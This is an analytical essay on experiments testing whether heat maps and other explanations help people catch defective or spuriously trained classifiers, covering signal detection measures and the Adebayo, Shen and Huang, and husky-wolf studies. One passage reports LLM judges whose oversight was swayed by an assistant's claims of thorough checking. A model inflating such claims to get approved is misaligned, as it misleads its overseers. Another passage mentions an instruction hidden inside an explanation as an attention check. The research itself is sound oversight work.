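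Naming the defect is stronger evidence of detection than a low rating. A participant who writes that the network relies on the hospital tag has probably found the bug, while one who only gives a rating of 1 may have disliked a wrong prediction. But people might name a conspicuous tag just because they saw it in the pictures, so the control group and the sound model are still necessary. Requiring a name also misses people who feel that something is wrong with the heat maps but can't say what, and they might still be right to hold back the model.

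Stated trust is easy to collect but is the least informative measure of detection. Pesenti and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "The outputs of the model are very predictable." A network that always follows the tag is very predictable, so a participant who had found the bug could truthfully agree.

What people say about a model can conflict with what they do with it. When Goyal and colleagues showed how much each feature had contributed to a prediction, participants who could see the applicants' gender rated the model as less fair, but they also accepted fewer women than participants without explanations did. Participants who saw the applicants' universities also accepted fewer women, but did not notice more unfairness. If the researchers had measured only perceived fairness, they would have counted the explanations as a success for the group that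 saw gender.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines *false trust* as the share of answers users judge correct that are wrong. For model bugs, the equivalent is the share of approved models that are defective. This measure is useful, but it depends on how many models were defective to begin with and on how readily people reject models.

### More suspicion or better judgment

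Suppose people who see only predictions flag 30% of defective models and 10% of sound ones, while people who also see explanations flag 60% and 40%. The explanations have doubled the number of bugs found. This would look like a clear success in a study that included no sound models, because the study could not measure the rise in false alarms.

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such a change. It assumes that each model gives a person some impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions vary, but on average defective models seem more suspicious than sound ones. The person flags every model above some threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of model, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, says where the threshold lies, and a lower value means that people flag models more readily. With H for the hit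 rate (defective models flagged) and F for the false-alarm rate (sound models flagged),

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with z(50%) = 0. With explanations, z(60%) = 0.253 and z(40%) = −0.253, so d′ = 0.51. With predictions only, z(30%) = −0.524 and z(10%) = −1.282, so d′ = 0.76.

| | Predictions only | With explanations |
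|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30% | 60% |
| False alarms | 10% | 40% |
| Hits minus false alarms | 20 points | 20 points |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Criterion, c | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The explanations made people flag more models as defective but didn't help them tell defective models from sound ones. Hits minus false alarms stayed the same, while d′ fell. With explanations, people flagged 60% of defective models and 40% of sound ones. People without explanations had a d′ of 0.76, so if they had lowered their threshold until they also flagged 40% of sound models, they would have flagged 69% of defective ones.

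Accuracy and false trust would not reveal this problem. If half of the models are defective, both groups are right 60% of the time. False trust, the share of approved models that are defective, is slightly lower in the second group (40%, compared with 44% in the first), because people who reject more models approve fewer defective ones. A choice between a sound model and a defective one would reveal the problem, because on the same assumptions people would pick the sound model 70% of the time without explanations and 64% with them.

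Greater suspicion might still be useful. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are defective. People without explanations would find 3 of the 10 and raise 9 false alarms. With explanations, they would find 6 and raise 36 false alarms. Finding three more bugs would justify 27 more false alarms only if missing a bug is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. But the 69% figure suggests that simply asking people to be stricter would be better.

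A real study would need roughly 500 judgments of defective models and 500 of sound models per group to show with reasonable confidence that d′ had fallen at all. With only 50 of each, the standard error of the difference in d′ would be about 0.4, which is larger than the fall itself.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, and others had advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with no help, a recommendation with an explanation lowered the response criterion, c, by 0.34, so people said "present" on weaker evidence. Neither sensitivity, d′, nor overall accuracy differed significantly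 between the groups. A recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, so the explanation wasn't responsible for the whole shift. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but knowledge made no difference to c. Recruiting experts may therefore not protect a study from this bias.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as judges of an assistant's restaurant recommendations. The judges accepted or rejected each recommendation and could see customer reviews that exposed any error. The experiment varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its answer. The judges rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations when the assistant gave no account of checking and 100% when it gave the most elaborate one. But the most susceptible judge's rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the two frontier models hardly reacted. An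 experiment with only wrong recommendations would have missed these false alarms and shown almost perfect oversight.

### What an ideal user could gain

When explanations don't help people, either the explanations contain too little information or people fail to use the information they contain. Guo and colleagues distinguish these cases by calculating how well an ideal user would do. This user knows exactly how often each signal occurs with each state of the world and always takes the action with the best expected result.

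Suppose again that half of the models are defective, and that a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Without any information, the ideal user averages 0.50. Now suppose that a heat map highlights the tag for 90% of defective models and 50% of sound ones. The best rule is to reject a model when the tag is highlighted and accept it otherwise. This rule correctly rejects 90% of defective models and correctly accepts 50% of sound ones, for an average score of 0.70. The map alone can therefore raise the average score by at most 0.20.

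People may already know part of what the map shows. In the signal-detection example, people were right 60% of the time from predictions alone. If their mistakes are independent of the map's, an ideal user who combined their verdicts with the map would still be right only 70% of the time, so the map could add 10 points. People actually gained nothing from the map, so the problem would be how they used it. If the ideal user had also reached only 60%, better training or a clearer display could not have helped.

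Guo and colleagues' proof that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user assumes that one fixed model produced the explanation. In a study with planted defects, the user doesn't know which model produced it. Two networks can give the same X-ray the same label but produce different heat maps, so even an ideal user can learn something new from a map. The classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained on explanations gives an estimate of how much there is to learn. With heat maps of flat shapes, it did 22 to 33 points better than guessing.

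But an ideal user, like that classifier, already knows what the explanations of defective models look like. The benchmark is therefore a fair target for informed participants, though it doesn't show how well blinded participants should do.

Because every heat map is slightly different, an ideal user who has seen each one once could memorise the right answers and score 100%. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar inputs and similar explanations together, and check that the ideal user does about as well on new data.

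They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In the hotel-review task, people's own judgments captured at most a fifth of the possible gain over guessing, so explanations had plenty of room to help. Heat maps and examples of similar reviews each contained 40% to 50% of the possible gain on their own. In practice, examples raised accuracy by 8 points (4 to 11), slightly less than heat maps did.

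In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Even an ideal user who already knew people's unaided answers would have learned almost nothing more from nearly all of the explanations. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. This null result is weak evidence about whether people can use explanations, because these explanations could hardly have improved their answers. The experimenters could have found this out beforehand by testing a few people without explanations.

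### Which examples people see, and in what order

A heat map explains one prediction, so someone must choose which predictions to show. Idahl and colleagues made a defective sentiment classifier by removing every negative film review that contained the word "movie" from its training data. On test reviews with that word, the model's accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word, so someone who reads the heat maps for 20 random reviews has less than an even chance of seeing the bug.

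Many experimenters show participants only examples affected by the bug. This is a sensible way to test whether people understand an explanation's warning once they see it, but it makes explanations look more useful than they are for an auditor who doesn't know which examples to open.

The order of the examples might matter too. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a model's mistakes first came to distrust it, while people who saw its successes first relied on it too much. Those participants chose the examples themselves and couldn't correct the model. Pesenti and colleagues ran two larger experiments that were closer to ordinary debugging, with 713 people in total.

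Participants saw blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly showed which part of the picture a classifier had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. They didn't know that there was no real classifier. The experimenters had placed the boxes themselves, so they could decide exactly when the "model" would go wrong.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the model's boxes were correct overall. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The experimenters measured how much each person's final box overlapped with the face (accuracy) and with the model's box (agreement).

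Average accuracy in the three groups was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75. The clearest effect was on agreement with the model's wrong boxes on difficult photographs, which was 0.19 for people who saw most of the errors early and 0.24 for the other two groups. Half of the wrong boxes overlapped the face by 25%, so even someone who corrected every box perfectly would have had an agreement of 0.125. People who saw many errors early were thus slightly less inclined to follow the model. They didn't report this in the questionnaire, and average trust was between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7 in all three groups.

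In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. Everyone then waited five seconds while the model supposedly learned from their feedback, and saw the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were correct. Average accuracy in that session was 0.78 in every group, and agreement was 0.61 to 0.63. On wrong boxes, people who had started with the worst model were slightly less accurate (0.68, compared with 0.69 and 0.70), but the difference is so small that the experimenters suspect it may be noise.

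This is good evidence that order matters little when people correct explanations one at a time and can see the right answer in the picture. Early impressions might count for more when people judge a whole model, because they have to combine many examples into one judgment. Experimenters can easily guard against this by shuffling the examples separately for each participant. When each participant judges several models, experimenters should shuffle the models too, since someone who has just seen an obvious bug may be more suspicious of the next model.

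## Deciding whether a model is fit for release, and why people judge by its predictions

An auditor's broadest question is whether to approve a model at all. Adebayo and colleagues put this question to 54 people in 2020 and concluded that people recognise defective models mainly by their wrong predictions, even when shown heat maps. This is clearly right for three of the four bugs they tested. For the fourth, a spurious background, their figures suggest that the heat maps mattered more than they concluded.

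### Four bugs and a sound model

Adebayo and colleagues recruited participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them had some machine learning experience. After a short guide to the breeds, they acted as the quality testers described earlier and rated how ready a model was for customers on a scale of 1 to 5. Each question showed dogs of four breeds, with labels and heat maps from one of three methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Everyone answered 21 questions, plus one repeat to check their attention.

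All the networks had the same design and sorted dogs into ten breeds. There were five conditions:

- The sound model had learned from ordinary pictures with correct labels.
- The spurious model had learned from pictures in which each breed had its own background. Beagles stood in a canyon, pugs on a highway and Great Pyrenees in snow. Participants saw it classify dogs on these same backgrounds.
- The wrong-label model had learned from pictures with completely random labels. This is a far more drastic bug than the 10% of flipped labels in the bird-and-dog network.
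- The re-initialised model had random weights in its last layer.
- In the out-of-distribution condition, the sound model classified breeds that were not in its training data.

These are the median ratings for three of the conditions, with the means in brackets where the paper gives them:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
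| Spurious | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

One of these medians must be wrong. If the median is 2, at least half of the ratings are 2 or higher, so the mean can't be below 1.5. The paper's text probably swaps the last two medians in the bottom row. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because participants firmly rejected the wrong-label model with all three kinds of map. They also rejected the re-initialised model and the out-of-distribution predictions, and the kind of map made no significant difference to either.

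Adebayo and colleagues report that participants could explain their decisions by choosing one of four ready-made answers or writing their own. The four answers were that the labels were wrong, that the labels were correct, that the map highlighted the expected part of the image, and that it didn't. People who rejected the wrong-label model overwhelmingly said the labels were wrong. They gave the same reason for the re-initialised model and the unfamiliar breeds, and seldom mentioned the maps.

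For the spurious model, most participants with each of the three kinds of map said instead that the map looked wrong. Yet their ratings varied more than for the other bugs, and some still recommended the model. For the sound model, 30% of participants with gradient maps and 40% with SmoothGrad maps said that the map had highlighted what they expected.

### Wrong labels are strong evidence

In three of the four defective conditions, people had good reason to judge the model by its predictions. A network trained on random labels can't do much better than guessing, which is right one time in ten. A network with a random last layer no longer matches the features it detects to the right breeds. In the out-of-distribution condition, every prediction was wrong because the correct breed wasn't among the ten that the network could predict.

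A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose a sound model gets 95% of labels right, a broken one gets 10% right, and the errors are independent. With four dogs on the screen, the broken model will get at least three labels wrong about 95% of the time, and the sound one about 0.05% of the time. Three or more wrong labels are therefore about 2,000 times as likely with the broken model. In the earlier example, the heat map highlights a tag for 90% of defective models and 50% of sound ones, so a highlighted tag is only 1.8 times as likely with a defective model.

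A participant who saw several wrong labels and ignored the heat maps was therefore using the evidence well. These three conditions can't show whether people can use heat maps, because nobody needed them. The wrong-label condition is also weak evidence about ordinary labelling errors. The bird-and-dog network with flipped labels still classified 88% of test pictures correctly, so a tester who saw four of its predictions would often have seen no mistakes.

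### The maps did change the ratings

The spurious model is the best test of whether people judged by the labels alone. Its labels should have been nearly all correct, because the participants' pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures. On matching backgrounds, the bird-and-dog network was right 97% of the time. People who looked only at the labels would therefore have rated the spurious model about as highly as the sound one.

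With two of the three kinds of map, the mean rating was lower for the spurious model than for the sound one. It fell from 3.77 to 1.98 with SmoothGrad and from 3.88 to 2.35 with the plain gradient. With Integrated Gradients, it rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.05.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps most likely helped people tell the two models apart. The pasted backgrounds might have looked odd enough to lower people's ratings on their own, but participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps also saw dogs on pasted backgrounds, and they didn't rate the spurious model lower.

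Adebayo and colleagues write that participants did not convincingly reject the spurious model. This fairly describes the spread of ratings, but a median of 2 out of 5 still leans against recommending the model. Whether participants failed depends on the company's rule for releasing models. If it releases only models with a median rating of 4 or more, their ratings would have stopped the spurious model with every kind of map, but with Integrated Gradients they would have stopped the sound model too.

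This last result is a problem for anyone who chooses a heat map method by its similarity score. Of the 15 methods in the bird-and-dog test, Integrated Gradients came closest to the ideal map of the spurious background, but in the user study it was the only one of the three that didn't help people tell the spurious model from the sound one. People also rated the sound model about a point lower with Integrated Gradients than with the other two methods.

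The study had no group without explanations. The paper calls the sound model the control condition, but people always saw that model with heat maps. So we don't know how people would have rated the spurious model from its pictures and labels alone, or whether the sound model would have been rated higher without any map. Comparing the three kinds of map shows that the maps affected the ratings, but it can't show that any of them was better than no map.

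### Guessing the label from the map

Researchers can also test what people learn from a heat map by hiding the model's prediction. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) did this with 150 crowd workers and included a condition without maps. Workers saw a picture and its correct label, and were told that a computer had mislabeled it. They then had to pick the computer's wrong label from five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the condition with maps, they also saw five views of the picture: a GradCAM map, a SmoothGrad map, and three versions that hid all but the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the image.

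The first experiment used 100 pictures with maps and another 100 without, and most workers took part in both conditions. The second was stricter. It used the same 200 pictures in both conditions, with separate groups of workers. Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their probable cause. This is the share of correct guesses:

| Probable cause of the error | First experiment, maps | First experiment, no maps | Second experiment, maps | Second experiment, no maps |
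|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network used only part of the object | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Network chose another object in the picture | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Object looks like something else | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Network relied on the background or scene | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| "Correct" label was itself wrong | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| All errors | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

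The maps made people worse at the task in both experiments. In the second, nearly all of the drop came from pictures of objects that look like something else, which made up 112 of the 200 pictures. People do well on these without a map. The four other options were picked at random from about 1,000 labels, so the network's answer was often the only one that resembled the picture. A map of the areas that influenced the network's answer adds little useful information and may distract people from the obvious choice.

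The maps might have been useful when the network had used only part of the object or picked out a different object, because the location is a real clue in those cases. Accuracy was slightly higher with maps in both, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The background errors are the most similar to the spurious dog-breed model. In one of them, the network labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although the picture had no curtain. The heat maps lowered accuracy on these errors by 21 points in the first experiment and 18 in the second. This is discouraging for using heat maps to catch spurious backgrounds, but the result comes from few pictures (18 in the second experiment), and guessing one wrong label is a different task from deciding whether to trust a model.

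Shen and Huang acknowledge that showing five views at once may have made each less effective. Still, in experiments with 1,150 people, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that participants were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when given uninformative explanations than when given none.

### Why a heat map counts for less than a label

People who know the subject can check a label at a glance, but a heat map takes more effort. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured how much effort people put in. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's suggestion (in most groups with an explanation), and then made a final decision. The final decision took less than five seconds in 44.8% of cases. Participants took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when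 it disagreed.

In one explanation, the researchers had also hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown this test, 87% failed it. The researchers concede that they had hidden the instruction too well, and it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. But a model that relies on a spurious feature, such as the background, creates a similar situation. It gets most labels right, so people have little reason to study its explanations.

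But the participants in the 54-person study had to check the model, and most noticed that the spurious model's maps looked wrong, so inattention doesn't explain the results.

Participants may have been unsure what a normal heat map looks like. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) reports that people judge a heat map by first picking out the features they consider important in the picture and then checking whether the map matches. The answer options in the 54-person study also encouraged this comparison, since they were about whether the map had highlighted what the participant expected.

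That standard can mislead people, because a model can focus on the right part of a picture and still answer incorrectly. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested it with a model that answers questions about pictures. Participants predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and they tended to expect a correct answer when a map showed the model focusing on the relevant part of the picture. Their predictions were right 56.87% of the time with maps and 57.18% without.

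The low rating of the sound model with Integrated Gradients fits this explanation. Its labels were good, so participants most likely rated it low because its maps looked wrong to them. They had seen maps from both the sound and the defective models, but they couldn't use the sound model's maps as a reference because they didn't know which model was sound.

Heat maps also show where a network finds information but not what it finds there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird species, for which the maps look almost identical because they usually highlight the head or upper body. A bright patch on a beagle's head could mean that the network uses the ears, the colour of the fur or a collar. This partly explains why maps didn't help with lookalikes in Shen and Huang's experiments. It's a weaker explanation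 for the dog-breed model with the spurious correlation, because the dog and the canyon are in different parts of the picture, so a bright patch on the canyon would itself be a warning.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that people who saw heat maps more often mentioned highlighted features such as legs and tails, while people without maps more often mentioned general attributes such as colour and background. The researchers warn that noticing a feature doesn't necessarily help people predict the network's output, and that maps may lead them to neglect important attributes that aren't highlighted.

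### An odd map and an unknown risk

A tester who notices that the canyon is highlighted still has to decide how much it matters. The model may be useless if customers photograph beagles in living rooms, but it may work well enough if the network uses the canyon only as a minor clue. Participants in the 54-person study saw correct labels and some strange-looking maps, but they never saw the spurious model classify a beagle on another background, so they couldn't tell how much the canyon mattered.

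This seems to me the best explanation for their hesitation, although the study didn't test it. 

Experimenters could do so by telling some participants how often the model fails on other backgrounds, and checking whether their ratings become more decisive.

When an explanation lacks information people need, they may supply it themselves. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. The interviewees studied three explanations, one at a time, and answered four questions about each. No single explanation could answer all four, but the interviewees rarely noticed. For example, one explanation was a set of curves showing how the score would change if a single feature changed. The curves don't show which features mattered most for the current score, but all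 nine people used the curves' size or shape to judge this.

Seeing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. One interviewee misread the curves, found that another explanation happened to match the misreading, and took this as confirmation.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online with ten questions each. Six could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only the explanation and a short note about it got 28.7% of these six right when they saw feature-importance scores, and 16.4% when they saw curves.

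Other participants had first practised with a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When the current explanation can't answer a question, the chatbot warns the user, explains why, and shows an explanation that can. These participants then took the test without the chatbot and recognised 65.7% and 60.6% of the unanswerable questions. Those who had practised with a version that gave only the warning recognised 49.7% and 34.3%.

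One of the unanswerable questions was whether a feature that mattered for one applicant was the most important for all applicants. A tester who approves or rejects a whole model after seeing a few heat maps is also generalizing from a few cases. But the online participants were mostly new to AI and worked with tables of credit data, so we can't assume the more experienced testers in the 54-person study made the same mistakes.

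### Familiar dogs and other objections

Adebayo and colleagues note that participants may have relied on the labels because they could recognise the dogs, and that it is unclear whether they would do so in a task they knew nothing about. The engineer with the arthritis network probably can't tell from an X-ray whether a diagnosis is correct, so she couldn't use the labels as the dog testers did.

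That doesn't mean she would make better use of the heat maps. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the fake-review experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. People are very bad at spotting fake reviews, and without help they were right 51.1% of the time. Highlighting the important words without showing the model's prediction raised accuracy only slightly. Showing the prediction alone raised it to 61.9%, and showing both raised it to 72.5%. The model was right 87% of the time, so people did better largely by following it.

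A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues cited this experiment as evidence that its main finding was already known. But the two studies measured different kinds of reliance. The dog testers checked the labels against their own knowledge and rejected models that got them wrong. The review readers couldn't check the labels, so they used them as advice. The second kind is much more dangerous for an auditor because it offers no protection against a defective model.

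People can miss a crude defect in a model when they see only a few of its predictions and don't know the right answers. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Each of the 83 participants saw eight predictions, and none fully worked out the rule. The explanations they saw left out the information that would have exposed it, so the experiment isn't a fair test of explanations in general.

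Another reviewer objected that participants could choose only one reason. Labels are more obvious than explanations, so someone who had used both would probably have chosen the label. Participants could have mentioned both in the free-text answer, but only 51 of 1,130 responses used that option, and only six of those mentioned both. These low counts don't rule out the objection, since most people will pick a ready-made answer if one roughly fits. Asking only about correct predictions, as the reviewer suggested, would be a better test because participants couldn't rely on wrong labels. The spurious condition came close to this, and participants cited the maps most often there.

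The reviewer who cited Lai and Tan also called the user study "not quite thorough". The reviewer said Adebayo and colleagues had not discussed in enough depth how the results might depend on participants' knowledge of machine learning, the number of examples they saw, or what they knew about the training data. The last point matters most for the spurious model. Someone who doesn't know that every beagle in the training set stood in a canyon would find a highlighted canyon strange, but wouldn't see why it is a warning.

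## Confirming a spurious feature that is already suspected

Unlike the dog testers, an engineer who already suspects the hospital tag only needs to find out whether the network uses it, and she knows where on a heat map to look. Two early experiments came close to this situation, but they had opposite results on how much explanations help.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For an image, LIME shows the patches that count towards the classifier's prediction and greys out the rest. To test it, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

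The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with explanations and answered the same questions again.

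| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise in mentions of snow is much too large to be chance, but we can't be sure the explanations caused it. The students had a second look at the same pictures, and being asked the same questions again may have hinted that they had missed something. No group answered twice without explanations, so we can't tell how much a second look alone would have increased mentions of snow. The students also didn't judge a sound classifier, and a highlighted patch of snow might have lowered their trust in that one too.

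The 12 students who mentioned snow at the start had worked it out from the predictions, although they also suggested other patterns. The explanations confirmed their suspicion. At least 13 others mentioned snow only afterwards, which looks more like discovery, but the conditions were very favourable because both of the model's mistakes pointed to snow and the bug affected every picture.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on a similar set of husky and wolf pictures, with proper comparison groups. Each group of 30 people studied pictures with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers on new pictures without maps. One comparison group never saw maps, and another saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the classifier.

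By the third session, people without maps predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, up from 55.7% in the first, so practice helped a little. People with the uninformative maps reached 61.4%. People using the six real methods scored between 67.9% and 84.1%, depending on the method, with Grad-CAM the best. The explanations in the 2016 study therefore probably helped. But the benefit depended on the task. On a set of everyday pictures, half of which the model had misclassified, people using the same six methods scored between 54.1% and 62.6% in the last session, compared with 58.8% for people without maps.

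Ribeiro and colleagues also asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers that sort texts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from newsgroup posts containing words that were unrelated to religion but correlated with the class. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of its training texts, nearly always in the atheism class. The researchers had removed many such words from the other classifier's training texts. The first classifier scored higher on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new websites (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers who saw explanations of both side by side were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. Again, the study had no group that chose without explanations, but anyone who relied on the newsgroup scores would have chosen the wrong classifier.

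### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues told their participants which feature to suspect. They wrote captions at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture.

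Fifty crowd workers then judged two of these networks, one trained with only correct captions and one with only random captions. Each worker judged a single network and saw four pictures at a time, with heat maps made by either Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. They rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network, and how confident they were.

The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of heat map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not, so an engineer who tried both would have gotten contradictory answers.

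The workers did worse here than with the huskies, although they knew exactly which two things to compare. One reason may be that the question was harder, since they had to decide which mattered more and a map can highlight both. Captions are also full of sharp edges, which the maps may have highlighted even when the network didn't rely on them. In the watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues, maps highlighted watermarks whether or not the network had learned to use them as a clue. A similar effect could explain why workers thought one network relied mainly on the caption to recognise cabs when it actually relied on the picture.

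TCAV scores, by contrast, closely matched what the networks relied on. But the experiment showed people only heat maps, so it provides no evidence about how people use TCAV scores. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) incorrectly reports that users were almost always right when they had the scores.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports a similar comparison, apparently with an AI model answering written prompts in place of human participants. Answers were right 98.33% of the time with a method that gives each concept a score, 71.67% with Grad-CAM and 65.83% with Integrated Gradients. The higher accuracy with concept scores is unsurprising, because the scores alone are nearly enough to answer the question.

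### How to check a suspected feature

Adebayo and colleagues gave guidance in 2022 on how to confirm a visible spurious feature with each kind of explanation. Applied to the arthritis network, it looks like this:

| Explanation | What the engineer supplies | What would support her suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | X-rays with the tag, explained for the arthritis class | The maps highlight the tag |
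| Concept activation | Example images of the tag, tested against the arthritis class | A high score that stays stable with different random pictures |
| Training-point ranking | A test X-ray with the tag | The most influential training images also have the tag |

With heat maps, the choice of which class to explain matters as much as the choice of tagged X-rays. The network learned to connect the tag with arthritis, so its output for healthy knees may hardly depend on the tag, and a heat map for that output may not highlight it.

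Concept activation tests only the concepts the user supplies, one at a time, though the software may show all the scores in one bar chart that looks like a complete survey of the network. A defective network may also get a low score if the user tests the suspected feature against the wrong class.

For training-point ranking, the engineer needs a test X-ray with the tag, and one of a healthy knee should be more revealing than one of an arthritic knee. If the most influential training images for the healthy knee are tagged X-rays of arthritic knees, the condition of the knee can't explain their influence.

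Even an engineer who does everything correctly can confirm a suspicion that is false. In the 2022 study, knee X-rays were one of the test cases, and these are the similarities between the heat maps of tagged knees and an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
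| Guided Backprop | 0.76 | 0.63 |

There is practically no difference with SmoothGrad. Concept scores, which raised no false alarms, are a better choice for confirming a suspected spurious feature. In the 200-person study, they were also the only explanation that led participants to reject the defective model, even among those who had been told what to look for.

As with the hand X-rays, none of this works for features that people can't see. For background blur, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.31 on knee images and 0.29 to 0.35 on dog images.

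### From a few maps to the whole model

Suppose the engineer looks at four tagged X-rays and all four maps highlight the tag. She will probably conclude that the network relies on tags in general. If she chose the four at random, she can say with 95% confidence only that the maps highlight the tag on at least 47% of tagged X-rays. That lower bound rises to 74% with ten out of ten and 90% with thirty out of thirty. If she picked the X-rays because they looked suspicious, these figures don't apply.

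Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, studied this step from single explanations to general claims. (Ribeiro had also led the husky study.) Their method turns a general impression into a rule about attribution scores and then checks the rule on many examples. It uses three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of all words (or other input features) that the rule is about.
- **Validity** is how often the score of such a word falls in the range that the rule predicts.
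- **Sharpness** is one minus the chance that the score of a random word would fall in that range, so a vague rule has low sharpness.

In the main example, a language model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" scores 0.48, the highest in its sentence. A reader might conclude that the model gives strongly positive words high scores. This conclusion can be written as the rule "words more positive than 'memorable' score between 0.48 and 1".

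The rule covers 1.6% of words and is very sharp (99.8%), but it holds for only 3.1% of the words it covers. Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1 to make it hold for about 90%, which reduced its sharpness to 28.6%. The wider rule means little more than that positive words rarely count against a film. The rule that common words like "for" score between −0.05 and 0.05 fails for more than a third of them, although "for" itself scored close to zero in the same review, as expected.

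They also simulated people who form rules after reading the explanations of 1, 10 or 30 reviews. Rules from a single review were unreliable. With ten reviews, only one way of forming a rule about one group of words exceeded 80% validity. Rules that started from prior beliefs about the model did poorly because those beliefs were often wrong. This should worry an engineer checking a suspicion, since she also starts with a belief about what the maps will show.

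About three hours of careful work produced nine rules that summarized the explanations better, though still crudely. The rules covered every word and had a validity of 89.4% on new reviews, but their ranges were so wide that a random score would have fallen inside them about 74% of the time. Even a perfect rule of this kind describes only the explanations, which may be misleading.

### Changing the feature and measuring again

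The engineer can check more directly whether the model relies on the tag by pasting it onto untagged X-rays, erasing it from tagged ones, and seeing how often the prediction changes. Experimenters already do this to establish the right answer, for example when they compute the spurious score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to prefer this approach. The theorem covers complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output for a baseline, such as an all-black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

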